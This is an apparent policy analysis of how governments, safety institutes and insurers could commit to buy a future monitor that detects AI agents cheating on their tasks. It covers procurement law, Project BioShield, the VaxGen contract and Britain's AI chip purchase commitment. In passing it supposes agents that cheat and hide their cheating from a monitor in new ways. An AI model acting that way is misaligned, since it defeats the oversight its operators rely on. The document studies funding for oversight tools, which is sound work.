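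The institute already makes similar comparisons. In recent tests of cyber capabilities, it found that two open-weight models, which anybody can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap had been six to ten months. To measure the gap, staff had to test rival companies' models consistently and repeat the tests as new models came out. Testing a monitor against several developers' agents is a different problem but requires much the same skills.

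Judging is also cheap enough to fit an annual budget. An institute could run the test with staff it already employs, so its short budget horizon matters much less. If CAISI closed in 2029, the sponsor could appoint another adjudicator, provided the contract named a successor. That would be much easier than replacing a missing £90 million.

The institute shouldn't both judge and pay for the same monitor. If it did, it could save a year and a half of its planned budget by finding a fault, and even honest staff might keep asking for one more round of tests. If somebody else holds the money, the institute has much less reason to fail a good monitor.

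The institute's skill creates another risk for the tool maker. Engineers who had spent four years testing monitors would know a lot about building one, and UK AISI already gives away its evaluation software, Inspect. A free government monitor might be very good for the public, but it would ruin a firm that expected to sell licences. Before investing, the firm would want a contract term that stopped the institute from using what it learned in the test to build a rival.

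The third argument for the institutes is that they are fairly independent of frontier developers. They don't sell AI models or need a particular company's monitor to succeed. But they depend largely on developers' permission to test unreleased models. OpenAI also supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and the Treasury expects OpenAI and Anthropic to give up to £200 million in model credits to a new British biosecurity laboratory.

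None of this shows that UK AISI is lenient with the companies. But a developer whose agents cheat often might prefer that nobody could measure the cheating, and could become slow to supply new agents for the monitor's test. The sponsor could reduce this risk by getting developers to agree in writing, before the tool maker starts work, to provide their agents until the end of 2030.

### What would make an institute's promise stronger?

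The main live proposal in late 2026 is a US bill to put CAISI into law, which would make it harder for a later commerce secretary to remake the centre by announcement. The science committee of the House of Representatives approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

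The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorise only $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. The six-year total of $120 million for the entire centre would just pay for one monitor. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, through an appropriation. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because the right figure wasn't yet clear.

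The bill would better equip the centre to evaluate AI tools than to buy them. The centre would evaluate AI systems under voluntary agreements and help develop standards for testing them, and governments couldn't use what companies share to regulate those companies. Buying tools isn't among the centre's listed duties, though the director could take other actions needed to carry out its work. The centre could hire only 15 experts under special pay rules, which seems few for a body that might also have to test monitors. The bill's provisions would expire five years after becoming law, so if Congress passed it early in 2027, the centre's legal basis would lapse in early 2032, little more than a year after the monitor was ready.

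There has been no public sign of a vote by the full House. If the bill doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to start again with a new bill.

British ministers said in 2024 that they intended to make the institute an independent body by law, but it is still a directorate. A possible model is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research and helped pay for the Alignment Project. DSIT plans to raise ARIA's yearly budget from £184 million to £400 million by 2029/30. The 2022 law that created ARIA stops ministers from dissolving it for its first ten years. A similar law for UK AISI would let it sign contracts in its own name and would make it harder to close, though Parliament would still control its money.

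A new legal form would probably help a tool maker less than a contract signed by DSIT with its own line in the ministry's plans, like the one for the Met Office's supercomputer. The ministry would also have to agree not to treat the money as an underspend while the research continued. DSIT could do this without a new law, but it has announced no such plan for AI safety tools.

UK AISI could start with a smaller promise that comes due sooner. Suppose a simpler monitor takes two years and $2 million to develop, has the same 40% chance of working, and earns $12 million if it does. The firm would then need only a 0.55 probability that the institute would honour the promise. If the monitor worked, the institute would owe about £9 million, or 15% of one year of its planned budget, around the end of 2028, well within the period the published figures cover. If DSIT signed the contract and paid on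 time, the next tool maker could see a real purchase, which vaccine firms said in 2005 would persuade them most.

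## Can public procurement agencies bind future governments?

Public procurement agencies buy what governments use. For the largest, $120 million would be a modest contract. In 2004 the American health department promised seven times as much for an anthrax vaccine still in early development. Agencies like this can afford the cheating monitor, so the tool maker mainly needs to know whether officials who sign in 2026 can oblige their successors to pay in 2030.

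Public procurement agencies in the United States and Britain can bind future governments, because a commercial contract outlives the government that signed it. But an American agency can usually cancel a contract lawfully and pay only for the work already done, so a tool maker with a valid contract could still lose the reward that justified its research.

### Why an American agency needs the money first

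According to GAO, Congress's audit office, the Antideficiency Act forbids federal agencies to commit the government to a payment before Congress has appropriated the money, unless another law allows it. An official who promised a tool maker $120 million for 2030 without such an appropriation would be breaking the law, and the tool maker probably couldn't enforce the promise.

Many appropriations last only a year. An agency has to sign its contracts within that year, though it can pay the resulting bills for another five. It must also spend the money on a need that exists in that year, and a monitor for the AI agents of 2030 might not count. Congress can avoid both problems by making money available until the agency has spent it. An agency with $120 million in such funds could commit the full price on the day it signed, and no later Congress would need to approve the money.

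The law also allows multi-year contracts, which generally cover up to five years of purchases. An agency can sign one with money for the first year only. If Congress doesn't provide the rest, the agency cancels the remaining years and pays the supplier for start-up costs it expected to recover over the whole contract, plus a reasonable profit on them. A five-year contract signed now would run until late 2031, leaving about a year to buy licences after the monitor was finished.

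However, Congress designed these contracts for steady purchases of established products. The version for the armed forces requires a stable design and no excessive technical risks, so a monitor with a 40% chance of working would be unlikely to qualify.

### What happens when the government breaks its word

In the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones. In return, they let the buyers count an accounting asset called goodwill towards their required capital. Congress stopped this in 1989, and regulators then seized two of the three banks that later sued together. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts. Congress could change the law, but the government had accepted the risk of such a change and so owed damages.

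The banks needed seven years to establish that much, and a lower court still had to decide how much they would get.

*Salazar v. Ramah Navajo Chapter* (2012) concerned Native American tribes that had contracts to run public services such as policing. The government had agreed to cover their overheads in full, but from 1994 to 2001 Congress provided only enough each year to pay any one tribe, not all of them. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that every tribe could collect the full amount, because a contractor paid from a large general budget does not have to find out how the agency divides it.

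The Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation, pays awards like these, so the winner doesn't need a new vote in Congress. But the *Ramah* decision would help a tool maker less if Congress gave the monitor its own budget line. When a budget line funds only one contractor, courts expect that contractor to know the line's limit. If Congress appropriated $40 million for the monitor, the firm might not be able to claim the other $80 million.

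### What a cancelled supplier can claim

The banks and tribes won because the government had breached its contracts, but termination for convenience is not a breach. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government's Convenience* explains that the government has a contractual or inherent right to cancel. Courts have read this right into federal contracts that left it out. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *49.202 Profit* allows the contractor profit on preparations and completed work but not "anticipatory profits" on the rest.

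Suppose the monitor passes its test in 2030 and the agency cancels before accepting delivery. If the agency repaid the full $20 million research cost plus a 10% profit, the firm would receive $22 million instead of $120 million. A firm expecting that payment would still need about a 0.67 probability that the agency will honour its commitment to break even, compared with 0.73 without the payment.

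The firm would lose much less if the agency cancelled in 2028, before anyone knew whether the monitor worked, than if the agency waited for it to succeed and then cancelled. After a 2028 cancellation, the firm would get back what it had spent so far and could start something else.

Getting the $22 million could be hard. The agency might dispute how much of the firm's research counted as work on the contract. A supplier whose contract is cancelled currently has a year to submit its claim. *FAR Council Proposes 90-Day Deadline for Termination Settlement Proposals* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) reports that the council that writes federal purchasing rules has proposed cutting this to 90 days, without reducing the information suppliers must provide.

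The firm could also challenge the cancellation. According to the legal guide *12.2 Termination for Convenience*, a supplier may recover its expected profits if a court decides that the government breached the contract. In *Torncello v. United States* (1982), the Navy had promised a firm its pest-control work while knowing that someone else charged less, and then used the cheaper supplier. The court held that the Navy could not use termination for convenience to escape what it owed. Later courts read that decision narrowly, and a supplier now generally has to prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion. An agency that discovered only in 2030 that it could copy the monitor for $1 million could probably cancel without breaching the contract.

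### British contracts and spending plans

During the First World War, the British government told the Swedish owners of the ship *Amphitrite* that it could enter and leave a British port if it carried enough approved cargo. The ship did so, but officials detained it. The owners sued and lost in 1921. The judge held that a government cannot bind its future executive action, because it must be free to decide what the country needs when the question arises.

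However, the judge distinguished the assurance about the ship from a commercial contract. A government that signs one, he said, must "perform it like anybody else or pay damages for the breach". The tool maker should therefore insist on an ordinary purchase contract with a price and a test, because a minister's letter promising to support the monitor would look much more like the assurance about the ship.

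British departments get their medium-term budgets from spending reviews. The 2025 review set day-to-day budgets until March 2029 and investment budgets until March 2030. A department can sign a contract with payments due after those dates, but Treasury rules require the Treasury's consent for large commitments in years without agreed plans. A chancellor can reopen a spending plan, and suppliers have no claim on it. But a department that has signed a contract owes the money even if the plan changes, and must cut other spending if necessary.

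British departments have no general right to cancel a commercial contract for convenience, so they commonly write one into the contract. The terms of that right, including the compensation, are therefore open to negotiation in a way that the standard American rules are not.

### The 2005 case for government sponsors

*How sponsors can do it*, a chapter of the 2005 plan by the Center for Global Development's vaccine working group, concluded that the American and British governments could both sign purchase commitments perhaps ten or more years ahead. It noted that the US government routinely enters long-term contracts and has waived its immunity from lawsuits over them. Government bonds are another example, since each administration repays money that its predecessors borrowed.

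The group worried more about how a commitment would appear in the budget. American budgets count both budget authority, which is permission to commit money, and outlays, which are the actual payments. A vaccine commitment would require no outlays until somebody made a vaccine, but Congress would have to grant the budget authority at the start, and that authority would count against that year's ceiling. Congress might then have to shrink programmes with certain and immediate benefits to make room for a vaccine that might never arrive.

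The Center for Global Development thought Congress could avoid this trade-off by having a committee outside the annual appropriations process write the law, or by raising the ceiling once, by the exact amount of the commitment. Either option would need political support, but the group saw no technical obstacle.

Britain looked simpler because its aid ministry could have signed a vaccine commitment without setting money aside or asking for a new law. The accounting rules of the time did not usually require a department to record a contract that neither side had yet carried out, unless its unavoidable costs exceeded its expected benefits. If a vaccine arrived, the ministry would pay for it out of that year's budget. The ministry had never agreed to buy a product that didn't exist yet, but it carried similar risks, including £2.4 billion of guarantees on loans to dependent territories.

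The group presented this as an attraction for sponsors. It is also a risk for suppliers, because the officials who sign give up nothing and their successors have to find all the money. In 2030, a minister would have to take about £90 million from existing programmes to pay for a monitor that an earlier minister had ordered. Commitments are harder to obtain under budget rules that charge the full cost at signing, but later governments can keep them more easily.

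A commitment to buy software is also less like a bond than it seems. A permanent appropriation already covers the interest on bonds, and missing a payment would make all of the government's later borrowing more expensive, whereas cancelling one software purchase would not.

The chapter does not discuss termination for convenience. The draft contract that the Center for Global Development published with it would have required governments to accept private commercial law, and the drafters assumed that suppliers could sue for damages or for an order to perform. An American agency buying under its normal rules would keep this right to cancel. The group was right that a government can make a binding promise, but an agency that cancelled under those rules would owe much less than the full price.

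### What Project BioShield bought

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and persuaded Congress that the country needed drugs and vaccines against biological, chemical and nuclear attacks. Companies had little reason to develop them, since the government was almost the only customer. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield and set aside $5.593 billion for ten years of purchases. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could agree on a price and quantity up to eight years before delivery, a limit Congress later extended to ten.

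The money came with time limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*, HHS could commit up to $3.418 billion by the end of fiscal 2008, and from 2009 to 2013 it could commit whatever remained.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* found that HHS had committed about $3.3 billion and awarded contracts for 12 products by 2014. HHS spent $652 million on 24 million doses of a smallpox vaccine for people who couldn't take the older one because of medical conditions. It spent another $530 million on 125,000 doses of raxibacumab, an anthrax treatment. HHS first ordered raxibacumab in 2006 and ordered more in 2009, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in late 2012.

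HHS paid for new products that took years to develop, but it also spent about $700 million on additional doses of an anthrax vaccine that had been licensed since 1970.

### The VaxGen contract

In November 2004, HHS signed the first and largest BioShield contract, agreeing to pay VaxGen, a small Californian company, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen had to deliver 25 million doses within two years and would receive nothing until it delivered.

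HHS officials put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, but GAO's *Project BioShield* (2007) found that this was only a subjective judgement. The timetable would have been unrealistic even for a larger manufacturer. VaxGen's officials told investigators that they had signed the contract knowing their chances were limited.

The requirements also changed while VaxGen was working. When the contract began, nobody knew what evidence the FDA would want before allowing emergency use of the vaccine. The FDA issued draft guidance in 2005 and a final version in 2007, after the contract had ended. HHS also changed its plans for using the vaccine, and VaxGen complained that HHS had raised the standard by buying the older vaccine as a stopgap.

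When VaxGen fell behind, HHS gave it more time but set a deadline of 18 December 2006 for starting the second phase of human trials, according to CIDRAP's *HHS cancels VaxGen anthrax vaccine contract*. VaxGen missed the deadline, and the next day HHS terminated the contract for default, meaning failure by the supplier.

Kadlec (2013) reported in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* that HHS had paid only $1.5 million under the contract. In April 2007, HHS and VaxGen settled for $11 million, paid by the government. Both sides gave up their claims over all three of VaxGen's anthrax contracts and changed the official reason for ending the largest from default to convenience. VaxGen's accounts show that the company had already booked $7.1 million of the settlement as owed to it for 2006. Most of the rest covered the cost of shrinking the company.

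VaxGen had spent more than $175 million on the vaccine, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in CIDRAP's *VaxGen sells anthrax vaccine rival firm*. The government had funded some of that work through the two smaller contracts, but that still left a very large gap. VaxGen eventually sold the vaccine to the maker of the old one.

The VaxGen case is poor evidence that HHS breaks its promises, because the vaccine was nowhere near ready. The main error in the investment rule was in s, the chance of technical success. But HHS also set the requirements, decided whether VaxGen had met them and controlled the money. Companies that had invested heavily in similar products told GAO they now doubted whether the government could define what it wanted. A tool maker would have the same worry if the buyer could replace the monitor's secret recordings halfway through the work.

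In December 2006, Congress changed the rules to let HHS pay up to half of a contract's value before delivery, as the supplier reached agreed milestones. For the monitor, a $10 million payment for a working prototype would cover the second half of the research, so the firm would need far less money from investors.

### What later Congresses did with the fund

A ten-year fund was supposed to reassure companies that the money would still be there. By 2013 Congress had taken out $2.291 billion, about 40% of it. It cancelled only $25 million outright and moved the rest:

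| Where the money went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Late-stage development of the same kinds of products | $1,825 million |
| Basic research on biodefence and infectious disease | $304 million |
| Preparing for and responding to pandemic flu | $137 million |
| Cancelled | $25 million |

Most of the money therefore stayed close to its original purpose but changed from pull to push funding. That may well have been sensible after VaxGen, but it was bad for a company that had begun research in 2005 hoping to win a purchase contract in 2012.

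Companies with signed contracts were much safer. HHS committed $3.3 billion of the fund and Congress took out the other $2.3 billion, so Congress took only money that HHS had not promised to anyone. A tool maker should give little weight to a large fund until a contract commits part of it to the maker's own product.

When the ten years ended, Congress went back to deciding the funding every year. It authorised up to $2.8 billion for 2014 to 2018, an average of $560 million a year, but appropriated only $255 million for 2014, the Congressional Research Service reported. Just before the fund expired, Kadlec wrote that before companies develop products for which the government is the only customer, they want to know whether it will be a reliable long-term buyer and whether Congress will provide the money. In its first decade, BioShield gave companies with contracts fairly good assurance on both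 points, but gave other companies much less.

### The cancellations of 2025

In May 2025, HHS ended an award to Moderna for late-stage development of a bird flu vaccine. The award was worth up to $766 million, including $590 million that HHS had added in January, days before the Biden administration left office. In August, HHS announced that it was winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes, and valued them at nearly $500 million.

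That total mixes signed contracts with proposals that HHS had not yet accepted. HHS terminated some contracts, removed the mRNA work from others and rejected several bids. It let a few late-stage contracts continue to preserve what taxpayers had already invested. Only the companies with contracts had anything to claim, since a rejected bidder had lost only an opportunity.

Neither HHS nor Moderna announced a termination payment when the bird flu award ended. The $766 million overstates what Moderna lost, because much of it would have paid for work that Moderna no longer had to do. The award was mainly push funding, and it gave the government the right, but not the duty, to buy the vaccine. A tool maker that had funded its own research in the hope of a sale in 2030 would have far more to lose from a similar cancellation.

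In 2024 the Biden administration pledged about $1.6 billion over five years to Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that the United States would give no more until Gavi had regained public trust. The pledge was not a purchase contract and depended on Congress voting for the money each year, so Gavi had no debt it could enforce in court.

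For a tool maker estimating h, the Moderna case is the more worrying of the two. Bird flu was still a threat, but the new leadership of HHS objected to the technology. Similarly, a future administration might agree that cheating agents are dangerous and still decline to buy a particular monitor.

### Which agency should sign?

General purchasing agencies are the weakest candidates. They negotiate standard terms under which departments can order existing products, and they usually guarantee a small minimum order or none at all. An agreement may last for many years without obliging anyone to buy, so no sensible firm would spend $20 million on the strength of it. These agencies could still be useful in 2031, by giving many departments a quick way to buy a finished monitor.

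Health agencies have the best legal model. BioShield let HHS sign contracts eight and later ten years ahead, with the money already in place, and HHS bought several products this way. But the law covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI. The 2025 cancellations have also made HHS harder to trust. Health agencies buy for emergencies that may never come, so a new minister can easily decide the money would do more good elsewhere.

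Defence departments can commit most credibly, mainly because they need such tools themselves. An armed force that gives long tasks to AI agents has a daily need for a monitor that detects when they cheat, and that need would continue under a government with no interest in AI safety as a cause. Defence departments also have to keep buying from the same kinds of supplier, which is why Kremer thought the US Defense Department would keep its word.

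The department's normal budget is less suited to long commitments than its reputation suggests, because the department generally has two years to commit research money and three to commit money for most purchases. Congress would therefore need to provide money without a time limit or let the department commit the full price at the start. A defence buyer might also insist on a secret version of the monitor, or one that works only on military systems, which would be of little benefit to the public.

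Suppose a defence department signed under the usual American rules, with the whole $120 million committed. If the firm saw a 10% chance of an unfair adjudicator, it could still break even with a cancellation risk of about 6% a year, or roughly a one in four chance of losing the contract over four years. A firm might believe the risk was that low at a department already using AI agents heavily, but few would believe it of a health agency after 2025.

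A cancellation fee would help a good deal. If the department had to pay $60 million for cancelling a monitor that passed its test, the firm could accept a cancellation risk of about 11% a year. The standard American rules don't allow such a fee, but defence and health agencies can sign agreements outside those rules, called other transactions, and negotiate the cancellation terms with the supplier. Moderna's award was one of these, so such an agreement protects a supplier only if the supplier negotiates that protection.

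Software purchases can be harder to cancel than vaccine purchases because software can be delivered all at once. A government owes the agreed price for whatever it has accepted. VaxGen would have needed years to deliver 75 million doses, whereas a tool maker could deliver every copy of its monitor on the day it passed the test. If the contract required one payment on acceptance instead of yearly licence fees, the buyer would have little time after the test to cancel before it owed the full price.

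A British department could go further and omit the right to cancel from the contract. The Treasury would then have to agree in 2026 to a payment that might fall due in 2030. That is a lot to ask for a tool that nobody has built, although Britain's advance commitment to buy AI chips suggests that ministers are becoming more open to buying this way.

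## What has Britain's advance commitment to buy AI chips shown so far?

On 6 December 2026 the British government announced contracts worth £146.8 million for AI hardware that three young companies are still bringing to market, following a promise ministers made in November 2025. This is the closest live precedent for the maker of the cheating monitor, because a government has agreed to buy AI technology that isn't ready yet, for more than the roughly £90 million the monitor would cost. The promise survived a change of prime minister, though the contracts came later than planned. Nobody will know for at least a year whether the government pays for what it ordered.

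### From an announcement to three contracts

In November 2025 Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, promised up to £100 million for inference chips, which run trained AI models. According to the news report *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, her department modelled this "first customer" promise on Britain's purchases of COVID-19 vaccines. Kendall conceded that the sum "sounds small" next to American and Chinese spending.

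Britain raised its commitment to £150 million before any firm had a contract. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), published on 8 June, announced the increase and said ministers would award the money that summer. The plan also made the commitment part of the £750 million budget for an AI supercomputer due by 2030. Another £250 million would go on specialised chips later, and the remaining £350 million on established suppliers' hardware and the data centre.

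Then the prime minister changed, and the government now labels the hardware plan a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". On 29 July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) notice *Expression of Interest* (2026), which sought a site for the supercomputer, still described the advance market commitment (AMC) as "upcoming". The first chips were to be running by early 2028, but DSIT did not yet have a building for them.

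Summer passed without an award. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026) then named the winners as Fractile, OLIX and Lumai. A different department, under a different secretary of state, had announced the contracts, which used up 98% of the money Kendall had set aside.

This is encouraging, but it was a fairly easy test. The new ministers were also Labour, and chip factories and engineering jobs suited their campaign to "reindustrialise" Britain. They could also claim credit before the government had to pay, and the ministers who have to pay may get much less. The Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) listed the chip contracts among the investments already "delivered", more than a year before the chips are due to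 run.

If the buyer were similarly late in paying the monitor's maker, by three months, the break-even honour probability would rise only slightly, from 0.73 to about 0.75. But the firm spends about $5 million a year, so it would also need another $1.25 million to keep its staff while it waited.

### What the chips have to do

The government said in *A decisive shift to power British AI*, a press release issued with the plan, that it would buy hardware that "outperforms current state-of-the-art hardware". It said advance market commitments generally rely on technical specifications agreed in advance, but it gave no figure in the release for the improvement.

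Measuring a chip is easy once both sides have agreed on the test. Engineers can run the same AI model on the new chip and the best existing one, then compare their output per second, per pound spent and per unit of electricity. Agreeing on the test is harder, because a new chip might be faster with one model and slower with another, or save electricity but cost more to buy. "Current" could mean June 2026 or the day the chips arrive, by which time the established manufacturers will probably have improved their own. A supplier would want its contract to settle all of this.

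DSIT planned to award the contracts itself, and the June release mentioned no independent adjudicator. Outside evidence does exist, since the ARIA-backed Scaling Inference Lab already runs real AI workloads on British hardware. The government is also spending £9.8 million on a machine at Durham University where firms can demonstrate their chips. A contract that relied on results from such a laboratory would give the buyer less room to find faults in order to save money.

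The government is also an investor in two of its three suppliers. Its Sovereign AI fund put money into OLIX in August and Fractile in November. Refusing to pay them would damage its own investments, so it has less reason to back out. But officials may also be tempted to accept a disappointing chip, which would hurt the researchers who use the supercomputer. This is close to the collusion that worried Kremer and colleagues. If a government took a stake in the monitor's maker, someone else should run the test.

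Strictly speaking, Britain's commitment is no longer much of an advance market commitment. The government has chosen three companies and has only £3.2 million left, so a fourth firm with a better chip would have to wait for the £250 million purchase. Britain now has three advance purchase commitments to named suppliers, which is good for those suppliers but brings back the grant-maker's problem of picking firms in advance.

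### When did the promise become binding?

The government called AMCs "binding commitments" in June, but it probably had no legally binding commitment to any chip firm until it signed a contract. Kremer argued that a public offer to buy can bind the buyer, but his argument depends on the offer having terms clear enough for a court to apply. The June release gave no price or test, so a firm suing on it might have lost, as the owners of the *Amphitrite* did.

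When DSIT was looking for a site, it stated plainly that organisations would respond at their own risk and cost, and that any later award would depend on the available budget and policy priorities. Those conditions applied only to the site, but a chip firm still waiting for the tender had little more protection.

The June release also included a second sum of up to £150 million, separate from the chip purchase. The state-owned British Business Bank planned to put it into a venture fund led by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investor, "subject to completion of due diligence and legal negotiations". Due diligence here means checking the investment's accounts, legal affairs and prospects, and the bank can withdraw if it dislikes what it finds. The government did not attach this condition to the chip purchase, but it could also withdraw from that until there was a contract.

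A chip firm that started work because of Kendall's announcement would have relied for about 13 months on a promise it probably couldn't enforce, while a firm that waited for a contract would have started about 13 months later. The monitor's maker would face the same choice. It could reasonably spend a little on early experiments while it waited for a contract, but not $20 million.

The commitment also hasn't shown whether Britain will pay after the period its published budgets cover, as it would have to for the monitor. The first chips are due in early 2028, well within that period.

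### Did the promise change what chip firms did?

There is little sign yet that the commitment has attracted private investment. By June, Fractile and OLIX had raised more than £320 million between them, including £165 million that Fractile announced in May. The total was over twice the value of the whole commitment, and neither company yet had a government contract under it. The commitment may have helped to persuade investors, but they were probably looking mainly at much larger customers. DSIT expected much of the value to come from later sales to the biggest data centres, in Britain and abroad.

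In the government's announcement, Walter Goodwin of Fractile said he was "delighted" by the contracts, and James Dacombe of OLIX called the commitment a statement of Britain's intentions. Neither said there that his company had spent more, moved faster or stayed in Britain because of the commitment. Some companies told Raconteur that they expected the hardware plan, which covers much more than the commitment, to have a good influence over the coming years.

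Stan (2026), in *UK plans to buy AI chips from British firms*, reported that the purchases were meant to stop firms leaving for the United States. The plan did not require the chips to come from British companies, but all three firms that won contracts are British. The government expects the contracts to create 450 jobs, but reaching that number would not show whether the firms would have left or grown more slowly without the contracts.

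A chip company that expects private customers can start work even if it doubts the government will keep its promise, because it has other ways to earn back its research costs. The monitor's maker may have only a few possible buyers, so it needs a firmer promise.

### A smaller promise to buy research

Sovereign AI, the government unit that runs the investment fund, also buys technology early through its R&D Procurement Scheme, which pays companies to develop and test prototypes with public bodies. Stotles' *Request for Information*, a tender listing from the spring, valued the scheme at £80 million. The scheme opened on 31 August with £100 million and had grown to £180 million by 2 December.

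The individual contracts are small. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) put them at £250,000 to £10 million, with most at £1 million to £3 million. Firms need no minimum turnover or cash reserves, and they keep the intellectual property they create. Firms that would otherwise struggle with cash flow may get some of the money upfront. In *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, the government said independent technical experts would help its staff assess the bids against published criteria.

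*British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (Cabinet Office, 2026) named the first two winners three months after the scheme opened. Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces switch between AI models without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword has an 18-month, £2 million contract to run freely downloadable models for the government more cheaply. *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme* (Wraight, 2026) reported that another round would open on 7 December.

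This kind of promise is much safer for a small firm. The government buys the research itself, so the firm doesn't have to finance years of work and then hope for a sale. An 18-month contract signed now would end in mid-2028, before the next general election is due. If a minister cancelled it, the firm would lose at most a few million pounds of expected income. As with a grant, though, the government has no duty to buy the finished product.

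One of the scheme's first four challenges is about the security of AI agents, and Sovereign AI runs it with the National Cyber Security Centre. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* asks for ways to assess the risks of particular agents, or to reduce them through "architecture, monitoring, and controls". The cheating monitor might well qualify. The challenge seems to be the closest the British state has come to ordering an AI safety tool, although neither of the first two contracts was for it. Sovereign AI also prefers solutions that many organisations can adopt, such as those built on open-source software. This preference would help the monitor spread, but could make licences harder to sell.

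A government that suppliers don't quite trust could get more from its promise to buy by paying for part of the research first. If the firm won a £3 million research contract (about $4 million) and was paid at the start, it would have $16 million of its own money at risk. To break even, it would then need a 58% chance that the government would honour the later $120 million purchase, down from 73%. With a contract at the scheme's £10 million limit, it would need only about 24%.

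### From chips to monitors

Britain needs computing power whether or not these three companies succeed. DSIT planned a core of established hardware for the supercomputer, so if a chip failed, the machine would be incomplete but researchers could still use it. The AMC is also part of a large project that ministers want to finish. An order for the monitor would not be part of such a project, so a minister looking for savings could cancel it without disrupting anything else.

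A department could fix this by ordering the monitor as part of a larger purchase of AI agents. The chip commitment takes up a fifth of the supercomputer's £750 million budget, and £90 million for the monitor would be 12% of a project that size. Officials would then have a practical reason to pay in 2030, because they would already be relying on agents that needed monitoring.

The test is harder to carry over from chips to monitors. An AI model doesn't behave differently to make a chip look slow, but an agent may hide its cheating from a monitor, and next year's agent may hide it in a new way. In January, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) set out plans for a British centre to speed up the creation of tools for testing AI systems. The centre might help write a fair test for monitors.

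Chips are also hard to copy. The government couldn't use coding agents to make a cheap version of Lumai's optical processor, so it has less reason to refuse delivery.

The planned £250 million purchase gives Britain another reason to pay for the first chips. Firms deciding whether to bid will look at how the government treated Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, and a dispute over payment could drive the best of them away. A buyer of safety tools could give itself the same incentive by ordering a simple monitor for 2028 and announcing a larger purchase for 2030. It would then have to pay for the monitor before suppliers committed to the larger purchase.

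## Would insurers pay for tools that reduce AI losses?

An insurer that covers damage by AI agents would pay fewer claims if the cheating monitor worked. The industry could also easily afford $120 million. American property and casualty insurers, which cover most business risks, have about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025).

Insurers rarely need to buy safety products because they can require their customers to buy them. This costs the insurer very little, but it gives the tool maker no promise it could enforce.

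### Requiring a tool and buying one

An insurer can charge risky customers more, refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards, or exclude some kinds of loss. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes how owners of commercial buildings responded to rising premiums by making improvements such as new roofs, which helped them negotiate better rates. The owners paid for this work, which also left the insurers with safer buildings to cover.

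Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking, similarly made cover conditional on multi-factor authentication, a second check at login such as a code on the user's phone. Their customers paid for the authentication.

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, says some insurers are starting to examine a customer's AI systems before agreeing to cover them, much as a technical auditor would. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should require good risk management before offering full cover.

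Suppose a large insurer announced in 2026 that from 2031 it would cover AI agents only at companies with a monitor that had passed the test. If 100 customers each bought a licence for $200,000 a year from the same tool maker, the tool maker would earn $20 million a year. But nobody would be obliged to buy those licences. Customers could choose a different monitor or a less demanding insurer, and the insurer could drop the requirement whenever it renewed its policies. An advance purchase commitment would require a contract in which the insurer itself agreed to pay.

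### Why a single insurer would rather not pay

Insurers sometimes spend their own money to prevent losses. Once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it keeps whatever it saves by reducing claims. Lower risk also lets it offer cheaper cover and win customers. But most business policies last a year, which weakens the incentive to invest in prevention.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer charges $1 million a year for each AI policy and expects to pay half of that in claims. If the monitor prevented 30% of the losses, the insurer would save $150,000 a year per policy. With 100 customers, it would recover $120 million in eight years, provided no customers left and premiums never fell.

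In a competitive market, a rival that hadn't paid for the monitor would notice that these customers had become safer and offer them a lower premium at the next renewal. An insurer that could keep the savings for only one year would need 800 customers, paying $800 million in premiums, to recover the price of the monitor. Trout adds that customers might stop buying insurance once their risk had fallen.

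Legal risk makes the purchase even less attractive. Courts sometimes hold insurers liable for safety services they provide, so an insurer that supplied a monitor might be sued if the monitor missed a problem.

The other problem comes from negligence law, under which a company usually owes damages only if it was careless. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. A company without a good monitor looks normal if nobody has one, but once one exists, every customer that hasn't installed it may look careless, and its insurer may have to pay. Trout points out that an insurer with a monopoly could therefore oppose research that raised the industry's standards. The insurer would have a much better reason to want the monitor under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes even if it wasn't careless.

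### When insurers paid together

Insurers have sometimes shared the cost of safety work that also benefits their rivals. In 1894 an electrical inspector called William Merrill opened a testing laboratory in Chicago with money from fire insurers. Electric wiring was new and caused many fires. The laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories, tested electrical products and let manufacturers label the ones that passed. Insurers and inspectors could then ask for the label instead of testing each product themselves. Manufacturers' fees eventually replaced the insurers' money.

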